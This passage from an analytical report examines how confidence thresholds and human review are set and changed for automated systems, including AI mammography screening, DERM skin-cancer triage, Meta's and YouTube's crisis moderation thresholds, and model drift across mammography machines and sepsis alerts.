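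The radiologists could override both features and often did. They rejected about half of the 2,233 alerts they were shown. They also sent 8,032 examinations with a normal tag to a consensus discussion and eventually found 20 cancers among them. The tag may still have made them less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a normal tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, although easy examinations would take less time even without the tag.

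The study reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Before statistical adjustment, the figures were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists could see the normal tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. Their correction seems reasonable and held up in several checks, but the result depends on it. The vendor also updated the AI models three times during the study.

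Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. This figure combines two separate effects. The alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers, while leaving the normal examinations unread would have lost the 20 that radiologists found there. A programme could keep both the readers and the alerts and find both groups, so the higher detection rate is not in itself a strong argument for removing the readers. The count of 20 also excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the study left interval cancers to later follow-up.

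| | Capital Region | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | Scores up to 5, later 7 | Low and intermediate risk | Tagged as normal |
| Share of examinations | 67% | About 88% | 57% |
| Readers for this group | One instead of two | One instead of two | Two, as before |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 7.0 and 8.2 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 5.7 and 6.7 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, without and with AI | About 2.8 in both periods, if the later study covers this programme | 1.76 and 1.55 | Left to later follow-up |

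Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies and found 22% more cancers detected with AI. In three randomised or paired trials, the increase was 13%, with a wide margin of error. They point out that confounding would produce this pattern. But MASAI by itself found a 29% increase, so the Danish and German gains are not implausibly large. It is unclear which part of each scheme produced them.

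### DERM and the second dermatologist

England's urgent skin cancer pathway is for patients with a suspicious mole or other lesion that a family doctor thinks a specialist should see within two weeks. At the trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk, staff photographed each lesion and DERM classified it. DERM reports the most serious diagnosis that crosses its threshold, even if a harmless one is more likely. If it classified all of a patient's lesions as benign, it proposed discharging the patient from the pathway. A dermatologist working for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, then checked the case within 48 hours and could send the patient on to the hospital.

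The new version of April 2022 proposed far more discharges. The table uses the figures in Thomas and colleagues.

| | Birmingham, old version | Birmingham, new version | West Suffolk, old version | West Suffolk, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges proposed by DERM | 1,393 (26.8%) | 1,486 (41.2%) | 168 (17.8%) | 297 (25.4%) |
| Overturned by the second reader | 502 (36.0%) | 588 (39.6%) | 81 (48.2%) | 146 (49.2%) |
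| Of these, discharged by the hospital | 197 | 232 | 9 | 38 |
| Skin cancers found among overturned cases | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DERM may have been right even when a second reader overturned its discharge. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 232 of the 588 patients in Birmingham, so for those patients the second reader had only caused a delay and extra work. DERM can also be wrong when there is no cancer. The 97 lesions that the new version wrongly labelled as benign in Birmingham included no confirmed cancers, but all needed a referral because they were precancerous or otherwise suspicious.

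Thomas and colleagues concluded that DERM performed well enough to drop the second reader for low-risk lesions. In Birmingham, this would have raised the share of patients discharged at that stage from 25% to 41%. They suggest that a company first show that its system meets its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. The new version of DERM had been in use at two sites for about six months. But the rule appears in the same paper as the results, which gives no indication that anyone had agreed to it before the data came in.

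The small number of melanomas is also a problem. The new version caught all 58 in Birmingham, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 93.8%, slightly below the 95% target. Adding the 18 melanomas in West Suffolk raises the lower limit to about 95%, but a missed case discovered later could bring it back below the target.

#### The missing cancers

In a commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noticed that the recorded share of patients with skin cancer was lower under the new version of DERM than under the old one, falling from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. Because a new algorithm shouldn't change how many patients have cancer, they suspected that many cancers were missing from the data, perhaps because patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. They also objected that DERM had not assessed a quarter of the 14,500 patients and that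 the paper gave no detailed reasons.

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) replied in *Response*, listing those reasons. The most common were that the lesion was too large for the camera attachment, open or ulcerated, or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. These patients had gone straight to a hospital dermatologist. This answers the second objection well, but it means that the results apply only to lesions that DERM can assess.

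The two sides agree more about the missing cancers than their tone suggests. The critics had assumed that patients waiting for a result were counted as benign, which Thomas and colleagues deny. But Thomas and colleagues accept that delayed biopsies probably explain the fall, that this could bias the accuracy figures for the second period, and that more missed cancers might emerge. They are reassured by the strong results of the old version, which had more complete follow-up.

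Most of the missing cancers were probably in lesions that DERM had correctly referred, so they wouldn't be DERM errors. The important group is the 464 patients at the two sites whom DERM would have discharged but whom neither the second reader nor the hospital had discharged. Under the old version, 11 of the 502 overturned cases in Birmingham were cancer. At the same rate, the 588 overturned cases under the new version would have included about 13 cancers. Finding none could mean that the new version was much better, or that some biopsies were unfinished.

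Even complete biopsy results would not cover the patients who left the pathway without a hospital examination because the second reader agreed with DERM. The company would learn of a missed cancer in this group only if the patient came back. Thomas and colleagues found no such case, but patients seen in October 2022 had little time to return, and some might have gone to another hospital.

In newer results cited in the reply, covering about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS sites, DERM continued to exceed its sensitivity targets. This much larger sample makes a serious problem less likely. But to decide whether to remove the second reader, a hospital would need the results for proposed discharges specifically, including how many patients still had no final diagnosis. The company's position in 2023 may have been right, but the published data were too incomplete to justify it.

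### Planning a change that can be judged

MASAI's 20% margin is open to criticism, but it was public before the results arrived. The Danish programme aimed to keep its "quality indicators stable", which leaves a lot of room for argument about how much worse an indicator can get. A better target would include a number, a deadline and the patient group it applies to.

The choice of group matters because a harmful change can be almost invisible in a programme's overall figures. Suppose a programme screens 60,000 women a year and removes the second reader for a tenth of them, and the rate of interval cancers in that tenth doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000. Interval cancers across the whole programme would rise from about 168 to 174, which is well within ordinary variation. Among the 6,000 women who lost their second reader, the number would rise from 6 to 12, and chance alone would produce 12 or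 more only about 2% of the time.

The Danish programme could have learned much more from its change in May 2022 if it had randomly assigned half of the women with scores between 5 and 7 to have a second reader. Both halves would have had the same software, waiting times and radiologists. The programme would have given up half of the additional saving during the comparison. With so few cancers in this group, a clear answer might have required several years or help from other regions, but the before-and-after figures may never provide one.

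Waiting two years before every change would be excessive, especially when a shortage of radiologists is already delaying screening. MASAI's researchers checked for obvious harm early. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no fall in detection. A programme could make a small change after a check like this and postpone any further loosening until the interval cancers are known. For skin lesions, where biopsies should take weeks or months, a hospital has less reason to decide before the results are in. It could require final diagnoses for a minimum share of cases, say 98%, before treating the evidence as complete.

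The plan should also specify which result would bring the second reader back and who would do the readings. This looks manageable in Denmark. At one to three minutes each, the 39,000 readings saved in 11 months would take 650 to 1,950 hours, or roughly one full-time radiologist at most. If the region has since given those hours to other work, it would have to take them back or hire someone in a field with few candidates. A hospital that dropped DERM's second reader would also need dermatologists who could resume the checks at short notice.

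The Danish simulations used version 1.7.0 of the software, and the region now uses version 2.1.0-B, so returning to the old limit of 5 would not necessarily restore the old level of human review. To do that, the programme would have to rescore past examinations with the current version and find the limit that sends the same share of examinations, and of known cancers, to two radiologists as before.

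## Changing thresholds during a surge in content moderation

A social media platform may have only hours to change a threshold, whereas a screening programme can plan the change months ahead. After an attack or at the start of a war, the number of posts that need checking can multiply in an afternoon, while the number of trained moderators stays the same.

Suppose a platform's classifier flags 10,000 posts a day as having at least a 50% chance of breaking the rules. Software removes the 2,000 that score above 90%, and moderators check the other 8,000, which is all they have time for. If the number of flagged posts rises fivefold, 40,000 need a moderator each day and 32,000 don't get one. Checking them later does little good, because a post about breaking news gets much of its audience on the first day.

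The platform can narrow the review band from either end. If the scores are calibrated and evenly spread between 50% and 90%, lowering the removal threshold from 90% to 58% leaves 8,000 posts for the moderators. The software removes the other 32,000, including about 8,300 that broke no rule. Raising the lower threshold from 50% to 82% also leaves 8,000 posts to check, but the other 32,000 stay up, and about 21,100 of them break the rules. Both changes loosen the deferral threshold, and the choice depends on whether the platform considers it worse to remove acceptable posts or to leave up posts that break the rules.

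In a war, the first option probably removes more legitimate posts than this, because witnesses and journalists share bloody footage that looks much like what attackers share. If only half of the 32,000 posts broke the rules, the platform would wrongly remove 16,000 a day.

### Meta's changes in October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing an estimated 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. UPI (2023) reports that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the three days after the attack. Meta also lowered at least three thresholds.

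The Oversight Board's December 2023 decision, *Al-Shifa Hospital*, gives the fullest account of the first change. Meta set up the Board to hear appeals against its moderation and must follow its rulings on individual posts. According to the decision, Meta lowered the confidence its classifier needed to remove violent and graphic posts automatically. Meta did this to prioritize safety, accepting that it would remove more legitimate posts by mistake. The decision doesn't give the old or new threshold.

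The second change affected Instagram comments. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories had increased five- to tenfold. Meta lowered the threshold for acting on hostile comments from 80% to 40%, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) gives the same 80% and 25% figures. The Middle East Institute says Instagram removed these comments, but users told The Intercept that comments moved to the bottom of the page and needed a click to display, so Instagram probably hid them rather than removing them.

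The third threshold determines when Meta stops promoting a post that may break its rules or comes close to breaking them. Reuters' *Meta says it’s stepping up misinformation enforcement during Israel-Hamas war* (2023) reports that Meta temporarily lowered this threshold too.

| Action | Where the change applied | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing violent and graphic posts | Israel and Gaza, all languages | Lowered, figures unpublished |
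| Hiding hostile Instagram comments | Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories | 80% to 40%, then 25% for the Palestinian territories |
| Limiting the spread of borderline posts | Not specified | Lowered, figures unpublished |

#### What a 25% threshold means

If the scores are calibrated, four in five comments that score exactly 80% are hostile, compared with one in four at 25%. With the old threshold, Meta was treating one wrongly hidden comment as equal in harm to four hostile comments left visible. With the new one, it was treating one hostile comment left visible as equal in harm to three wrongly hidden ones. Fewer than three in four hidden comments would be harmless, because most would score above the threshold. Hiding a comment is also milder than banning a suspected scam advertiser, for which Meta wanted 95% certainty.

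According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. A lower threshold would make sense if the aim was to leave a similar number of hostile comments visible everywhere, but it put Palestinians who had broken no rule at higher risk of having their comments hidden than people in Lebanon or Egypt.

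The Intercept quotes an audit, commissioned by Meta, which found that the company's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta had also acknowledged internally that it was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Lowering the threshold for Israel therefore could not affect hostile Hebrew comments that no classifier had scored.

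The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages about a change, probably the same one, that made Instagram stricter with Palestinians' comments within a week of the attack. At least one engineer objected that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the change and told the BBC that it was a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content".

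#### An appeal that no person read

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed it. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because Meta's classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether it showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. Meta also decided that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up with a warning screen because the user was raising awareness, so it restored the video with one. The Board agreed with the warning screen but objected to Meta keeping the video out of recommendations to adults.

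The Board said the lower removal threshold may have made the mistake more likely. But if the classifiers' confidence was high enough to reject the appeal, the software might well have removed the video under the old threshold too. Deciding the appeal automatically was the clearer failure, because a classifier that has misclassified a video will probably do so again. Human review of the appeal would have given the user a chance of getting the video restored under either threshold.

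Under Meta's emergency measures, when specialist staff decided that a video broke the rules, software removed every matching copy. Meta withheld the "strikes" that usually follow a removal and can lead to an account's suspension. The decision mentions withholding strikes only for matching copies. The classifier's removals under the lower threshold were probably more likely to be mistakes, since no person had judged any copy of those posts.

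#### How long the change lasted

Meta called the lower removal threshold temporary but had not restored the old one by 11 December, about two months after the attack. No public source gives the date it did. The Board made no recommendations in the case, so Meta said it would not publish further updates, as PBS reported.

In December 2024, the BBC reported that Meta had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war. Meta did not say when, and the article doesn't mention the removal threshold specifically. If the reversal included that threshold, the lower threshold lasted between two and 14 months. Meta (2025), the company's final update on its response to the audit, does not mention restoring thresholds.

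#### How much the thresholds contributed

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases in which online platforms, mainly Instagram and Facebook, removed or suppressed content about the war. In all but one, the content supported Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal a restriction on their account. The organisation had asked the public for examples and warns that they may not be representative. The cases came from more than 60 countries, but the lower removal threshold applied only to posts from Israel and Gaza, so it can't explain most of them. Human Rights Watch also blames Meta's rules, particularly a broad ban on praising organisations the company considers dangerous.

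The BBC compared a year of audience data before the attack with a year after it. Engagement, which includes comments, reactions and shares, fell by 77% on the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news organisations. It rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by almost 100% for 30 Arabic-language news sources based elsewhere. Of the three changes, the limit on promoting borderline posts seems the most likely to reduce a news page's audience. Meta told the BBC that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of a threshold.

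A shortage of moderators can also leave reported posts unchecked. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) covers two Facebook posts and a comment from November 2023, which some users considered antisemitic or a call for violence. Software closed reports about the comment because it had not prioritised them for human review within 48 hours. It closed the first report about one of the posts for the same reason. That post had about 8 million views and eventually drew 951 reports, some of which moderators read. Automated tools closed the users' appeals in all three cases. The Board agreed with Meta that the content should stay up, but software with a 48-hour limit could close a report about a real threat in the same way. In a surge, more reports reach the limit even if nobody changes a threshold.

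### YouTube without its moderators in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic closed YouTube's offices and many of its moderators could not work, so the company let software remove more videos without human review. Because it expected more mistakes, it generally withheld strikes for these removals unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

YouTube's transparency reports show what happened in the next quarter.

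| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6.1 million | About 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals almost doubled, but reinstatements almost quadrupled, so the removals had probably become less accurate. The figures can't show how many removals were wrong, because people appealed fewer than 3% of them and, as with Michigan's fraud findings, the success rate of those appeals can't be applied to the rest.

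In an August 2020 blog post, YouTube said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. For child safety and violent extremism, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It also put more staff on appeals. In September, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that YouTube was bringing back human moderators. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

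YouTube restored much of its human review within about six months, and outsiders could see the rise in reinstatements in its routine reports. Meta's measures in 2023 are much harder to assess, because its figures do not separate out the posts that its software removed only because of the lower threshold. YouTube also had an easier decision about when to stop, since it could return to its usual process once its moderators were back at work, while a platform responding to a war has no such obvious date.

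### Meta's higher threshold in 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less serious violations, Meta would usually wait for a user to report a post before acting. It had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

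On the invented platform, raising the removal threshold from 90% to 95% would send moderators about 1,000 more posts on a normal day, unless the platform left those posts up. The other part of the plan, waiting for reports, sends them fewer posts, because a post that breaks a minor rule never reaches a moderator if nobody reports it. Waiting for reports therefore loosens the deferral threshold, even though the platform removes less.

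Meta reported that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Some of that drop must have come from removing less content. WIRED reported that Meta's removals worldwide fell by about a third, from just under 2.4 billion items to 1.6 billion. If removals in the United States fell by the same proportion, the share of removals that were mistaken fell by about a quarter, so accuracy also improved.

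Harmful content became somewhat more common. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta described these increases as small, which they are as a share of all views, but on a platform with billions of users even 0.01% of views is a very large number.

Critics had expected worse results than Meta later reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in February 2025 that Meta might stop acting on about 277 million pieces of harmful content a year. It is unclear from Meta's later figures whether the group was right, because Meta relaxed some of its rules when it raised the threshold. The figures don't count hateful posts that the new rules allow as violations.

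Averages could also hide a large rise in abuse against one group. The audit had recommended that Meta track how often people see content that attacks particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Meta decided to take no further action on this, citing limited resources.

#### What Meta publishes about its thresholds

The Oversight Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it decides when software should leave a post alone, send it to a moderator or remove it. In its update for the second half of 2024, Meta marked the request as complete and pointed to several pages on its website. But the thresholds it mentioned there were for penalties on accounts. In the January 2022 version of the main page it cited, Meta doesn't explain how it chooses the score that triggers an action.

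The Board has also asked Meta for the number of automated removals under each rule and the share reversed after human review. These figures would make it much easier to judge an emergency change. Meta said it was preparing an overview of its accuracy to share confidentially with the Board. The Board could then challenge a bad result, but users and outside researchers would still have to rely on the Board's account.

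### Replacing reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use systems built on large language models for more of its moderation and rely less on outside contractors, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta said it would switch to these systems only where they had consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the systems found more than twice as much prohibited content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

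By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. People usually still handled appeals. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says that Meta planned to replace more than 90% of the review work for some types of content by the end of the year. Some headlines wrongly implied that this figure covered all of Meta's reviewers.

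Meta could make this change without moving any threshold. Suppose the invented platform still sends every post scored between 50% and 90% for review, but a language model now checks half of them. Coverage rises from 20% to 60% of flagged posts. A chart of posts sent for review would show no change, so the platform would need to count human reviews separately.

A language model can help in a surge because a company can run more copies of it within minutes. If the model is accurate, the platform may not need to remove posts on weaker evidence. But a crisis also brings new slogans, places and images that earlier tests did not include, and the model can misjudge thousands of similar posts in the same way. Human reviewers would be less likely to all make the same mistake, but a company that has dismissed most of them can't rehire them within hours.

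*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes a November Guardian report in which Meta employees complained of "skeleton teams", some with only half their former staff. They said the new moderation systems often removed legitimate posts, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

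Both accounts could be true. A system could make far fewer mistakes on English-language spam and more on Arabic posts about a war, and still do better on average. The employees may also see an unusually large number of failures because people contact them when something has gone wrong. Test results for each language, and for past crises the models had not seen in training, would help settle the question.

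The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces new research on using language models to moderate content. The Board sees benefits, including better moderation in less widely used languages and less exposure to disturbing content for reviewers. But it says the models still handle sarcasm and coded language poorly, and it questions whether they can protect human rights in a crisis. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system and has asked the public how platforms should send posts to human reviewers and test the models.

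An older Oversight Board paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, describes a change that made Meta's software send more cases to people. The software had removed a breast cancer awareness post because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. Meta then improved how Instagram detects such context, and in 30 days in early 2023 the software sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. A platform could prepare similar rules for war footage before it needs them.

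### Planning an emergency change

Emergency thresholds should be triggered by a measurement, so that staff don't have to decide under pressure which events count as a crisis. The hypothetical platform might allow an emergency threshold once flagged posts have exceeded twice its review capacity for six hours, and end it once they have stayed within capacity for three days. A manager would still have to approve the emergency threshold, since a burst of spam could meet the first condition without justifying the removal of news footage.

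A threshold change during a surge should apply only to the content that is surging. A surge in graphic videos from one region does not justify lowering the threshold for insults, or for videos from elsewhere. The platform should also check how well its classifier works in the languages involved. Where it has no reliable scores, bringing in reviewers who know the language is likely to help more than any threshold. In November 2024, Meta began sending Arabic posts first to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect, and it expects this to help in future surges.

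Appeals and audits help protect people from mistakes, but they use some of the scarce reviews. If the platform lowers its removal threshold to 58%, it wrongly removes about 8,300 posts a day. Suppose 10% of the people affected appeal, along with 2% of those whose posts did break the rules. That makes about 1,300 appeals, or 16% of the moderators' time. Moderators could also audit 300 of the emergency removals each day. They should find about 80 legitimate posts, and 100 or more would be a strong sign that the classifier is doing worse than its scores suggest. To make room for these 1,600 reviews, the platform has to lower the threshold further, to about 56%, but this is still better than letting the classifier judge appeals against its own decisions.

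No one should receive a strike for a post that the software removed only because of the emergency threshold. The platform could also put warning screens on posts between the emergency threshold and the usual one instead of removing them. If it removed them, it would have about 320,000 posts to reconsider after ten days of the emergency. With 4,000 spare reviews a day, that would take 80 days, and by then few people would still be looking for the footage.

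The emergency threshold should expire automatically, like an urgent change at the firm in the £50 example, and each extension should require new audit results. Meta described its 2023 change as temporary but gave no end date, so the description had little practical effect.

Meta had had a Crisis Policy Protocol since 2022 to guide its response, but users learned about the lower removal threshold mainly from the Board. A platform can immediately announce which rules and regions an emergency change covers and when it will expire, though it may have to keep the exact threshold private while people are trying to get around it. Within a month after the change ends, the platform could publish the normal and emergency thresholds, the dates, the audit results, the number of posts removed only because of the change, and the share of those posts it later restored.

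## Noticing drift when the threshold has not been changed

Suppose the firm in the £50 example has kept its 6% cutoff and hired enough reviewers for all 8,000 deferred disputes. It then installs a new version of its model, which turns out to be overconfident. When the true chance of error is 10%, the new version estimates 6%, and it understates every other risk in the same proportion. The next day, reviewers receive 5,000 disputes instead of 8,000, although the cutoff is still 6%.

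The 6% cutoff now has the effect that a 10% cutoff had before, with the same 180 extra errors and £3,000 loss a day. A manager would have needed approval and an expiry date to raise the cutoff to 10%, but this change needed neither if the firm treated the new model as a routine upgrade.

The new scores also understate the error rate. They predict 420 errors among the 95,000 disputes that the system now decides, or 0.44%, but the real number is 700, or 0.74%. The error rate used to be 0.50%, so a manager who trusted the scores would think it had fallen when it had risen.

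Deferrals can drop without a fault, because a more accurate model would score fewer disputes as uncertain. The firm can find out whether there is a fault by scoring one day's disputes with both versions and having people check 300 of the 3,000 that only the old version would have deferred. They should find about 14 errors if the new scores are right, and about 24 if the new version is overconfident in the way described.

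### Working out what changed

The cases, the equipment that supplies the data, the model and the reviewers can all change what a fixed threshold does.

| What changed | Example at the firm | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | A holiday sale brings more complicated disputes | See whether disputes with a given score still go wrong as often as before |
| Equipment | A redesigned dispute form leaves a field blank | Compare scores from the old and new forms |
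| Model | The new version reports 6% when the risk is 10% | Score a fixed set of old disputes again |
| Reviewers | Staff approve cases at a glance | Plant disputes with known answers in the queue |

The right response depends on the cause. If the disputes are riskier and the scores are still accurate, the firm needs more reviewers and can keep the same cutoff. If a blank field has lowered every score, more reviewers won't help, because the risky disputes never reach them. In practice, several causes often occur together.

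### Recalibrating a mammography system in London

Google tested its mammography software at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it influence care. The software was meant to replace the second of two human readers. When it disagreed with the first reader, the case would go to arbitration, so unnecessary recalls by the software would also create work for people.

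The sites belonged to two screening services. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the researchers used data from around 2016 to choose a threshold for each service. After about two weeks, they compared the software's recall rate with the first reader's. They wanted the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. The software's recall rate was far above the target at both services, so the researchers set new thresholds using the images collected during the trial.

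| | Service 1, old threshold | Service 1, new threshold | Service 2, old threshold | Service 2, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,358 | 1,862 | 2,320 | 3,726 |
| Recalled by the software | 11.3% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 10% |
| Recalled by the first reader | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Difference in percentage points | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The reset barely worked at service 1, partly because the first reader recalled more women in the second period. If the first reader's recall rate had stayed at 3.8%, the difference would have been 2.9 points and the software would have missed the target. At service 2, the software missed the target by a wide margin.

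The researchers used recall rates because they did not yet have the outcomes to measure accuracy. British women normally attend screening every three years, and the earlier part of the study had followed them for 39 months to count the cancers that readers missed. The London trial had only the cancers found at the screening itself, 73 among 9,266 examinations. A recall rate can show that the software flags far more women than a radiologist does, but not how many of the extra women have cancer or how many cancers the higher threshold would miss.

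The software ranked the images as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But it recalled women at nearly twice the 6.5% rate seen in the older data, which came from five services. A team that monitored only the area under the curve would have missed this increase.

The study names several likely causes. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The human readers had also changed since 2016 and now gave fewer false alarms, especially at service 2. The mix of women changed too, even between the two periods of the trial. The researchers expect that a new threshold can correct moderate drift, but that a large change in the images may require retraining the model.

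#### Why weekly figures hide drift

Suppose a service screens 400 women a week, roughly the size of service 1. If the software's true recall rate stays at 6.7%, the weekly figure can still vary from about 4% to 9% by chance alone. About three of those 400 women have a cancer that screening will find, which is far too few to show a change in detection. Pooling eight weeks of data narrows the range for the recall rate to roughly 6% to 7.5%, but a real problem could then last two months before anyone saw it.

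The gap between the software's recall rate and the first readers' also depends on how many women are attending for the first time. In the older data, first readers recalled 11.8% of first-time attenders, while the software recalled 7.1%. Among returning women, the rates calculated from the overall figures are about 4.5% for the first readers and 6.4% for the software. About one woman in seven was attending for the first time, and the software's overall recall rate was one percentage point higher. If three in ten had been first-timers, the two rates would have been almost equal. A service could therefore seem to meet its two-point target just because more new women came that month. Separate figures for new and returning women would avoid this, but each would be based on fewer cases.

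### The same cutoff on different machines

A programme with several kinds of mammography machine can have this problem from the first day. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 past examinations from six sites in a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. They first chose one cutoff for all the machines and then a separate cutoff for each.

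| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the shared cutoff of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers missed at the shared cutoff | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Separate cutoff | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at the separate cutoff | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers missed at the separate cutoff | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

The table includes only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Differences between the women don't seem to explain the low Philips scores, because the gap was still about ten points after adjusting for age, breast density and other factors. The researchers suspect that the developer trained the software on too few Philips images. A separate cutoff for Philips machines helped, but the software still missed almost a quarter of the cancers on them, so the programme might do better not to use it on those machines.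 The exact cutoffs are uncertain because the researchers chose and tested them on the same data.

The programme and its radiologists had not known about these differences. A radiologist who reads images from all three machines could easily misunderstand a score of 20, which is suspicious on the Philips machine and unremarkable on the other two. A site that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the shared cutoff would go from flagging nearly a quarter of women to one in 20.

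*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of mistake with three AI systems and Swedish data. When thresholds set on Philips images were applied to GE images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Thresholds set on GE images raised detection on Philips images by 11% to 33%, but also raised false alarms by 63% to 442%. When the women used to set the threshold differed in age from the women screened, detection changed by −0.2% to +27%. A mismatch in breast density raised detection by 1% to 16%.

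The direction of the error depends on the software. In the Swiss study, Philips images needed the lowest cutoff, but the Swedish thresholds set on Philips images were too high for GE machines. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another hospital's correction for its machines if the two use different AI products.

Even machines of the same model can differ. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers the settings of 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom. For each of the seven models, between two and seven versions of the workstation software were in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each processed their images differently.

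Mackenzie and colleagues also followed 26 Hologic machines that one hospital department had tested between 2011 and 2024. At any one time, the group was running two to six different software versions. One of these was the upgrade that caused the jump in recalls at the British programme that needed a separate threshold for each version. People could hardly see the difference in the images.

The audit did not test whether these settings affect AI scores, and many of them may not. But a screening service that wants to investigate a change in its recall rate needs the machine's settings stored with every score. Storing them takes some work, because manufacturers keep the information in different parts of the image file and often write it in undocumented codes. Some upgrades cannot be reversed, which is another reason to test them before use.

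### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that the first version of Epic's sepsis model would produce at hospitals in four health systems, using a fixed threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 patient | Three weeks after |
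|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can't fully explain the change. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer on the wards would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share to about 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients) without adding any alerts. The other 410 alerts must have come from new patients who were more seriously ill, or from the model giving higher scores to patients with the same risk of sepsis.

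The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not say how much of the spike came from sicker patients and how much from the model overestimating their risk. They could have tested this by following patients with a given score. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. If hospitals simply had sicker patients, about the same share of those who scored 6 would develop sepsis as before, but if COVID-19 had made the model overestimate their risk, a smaller share would.

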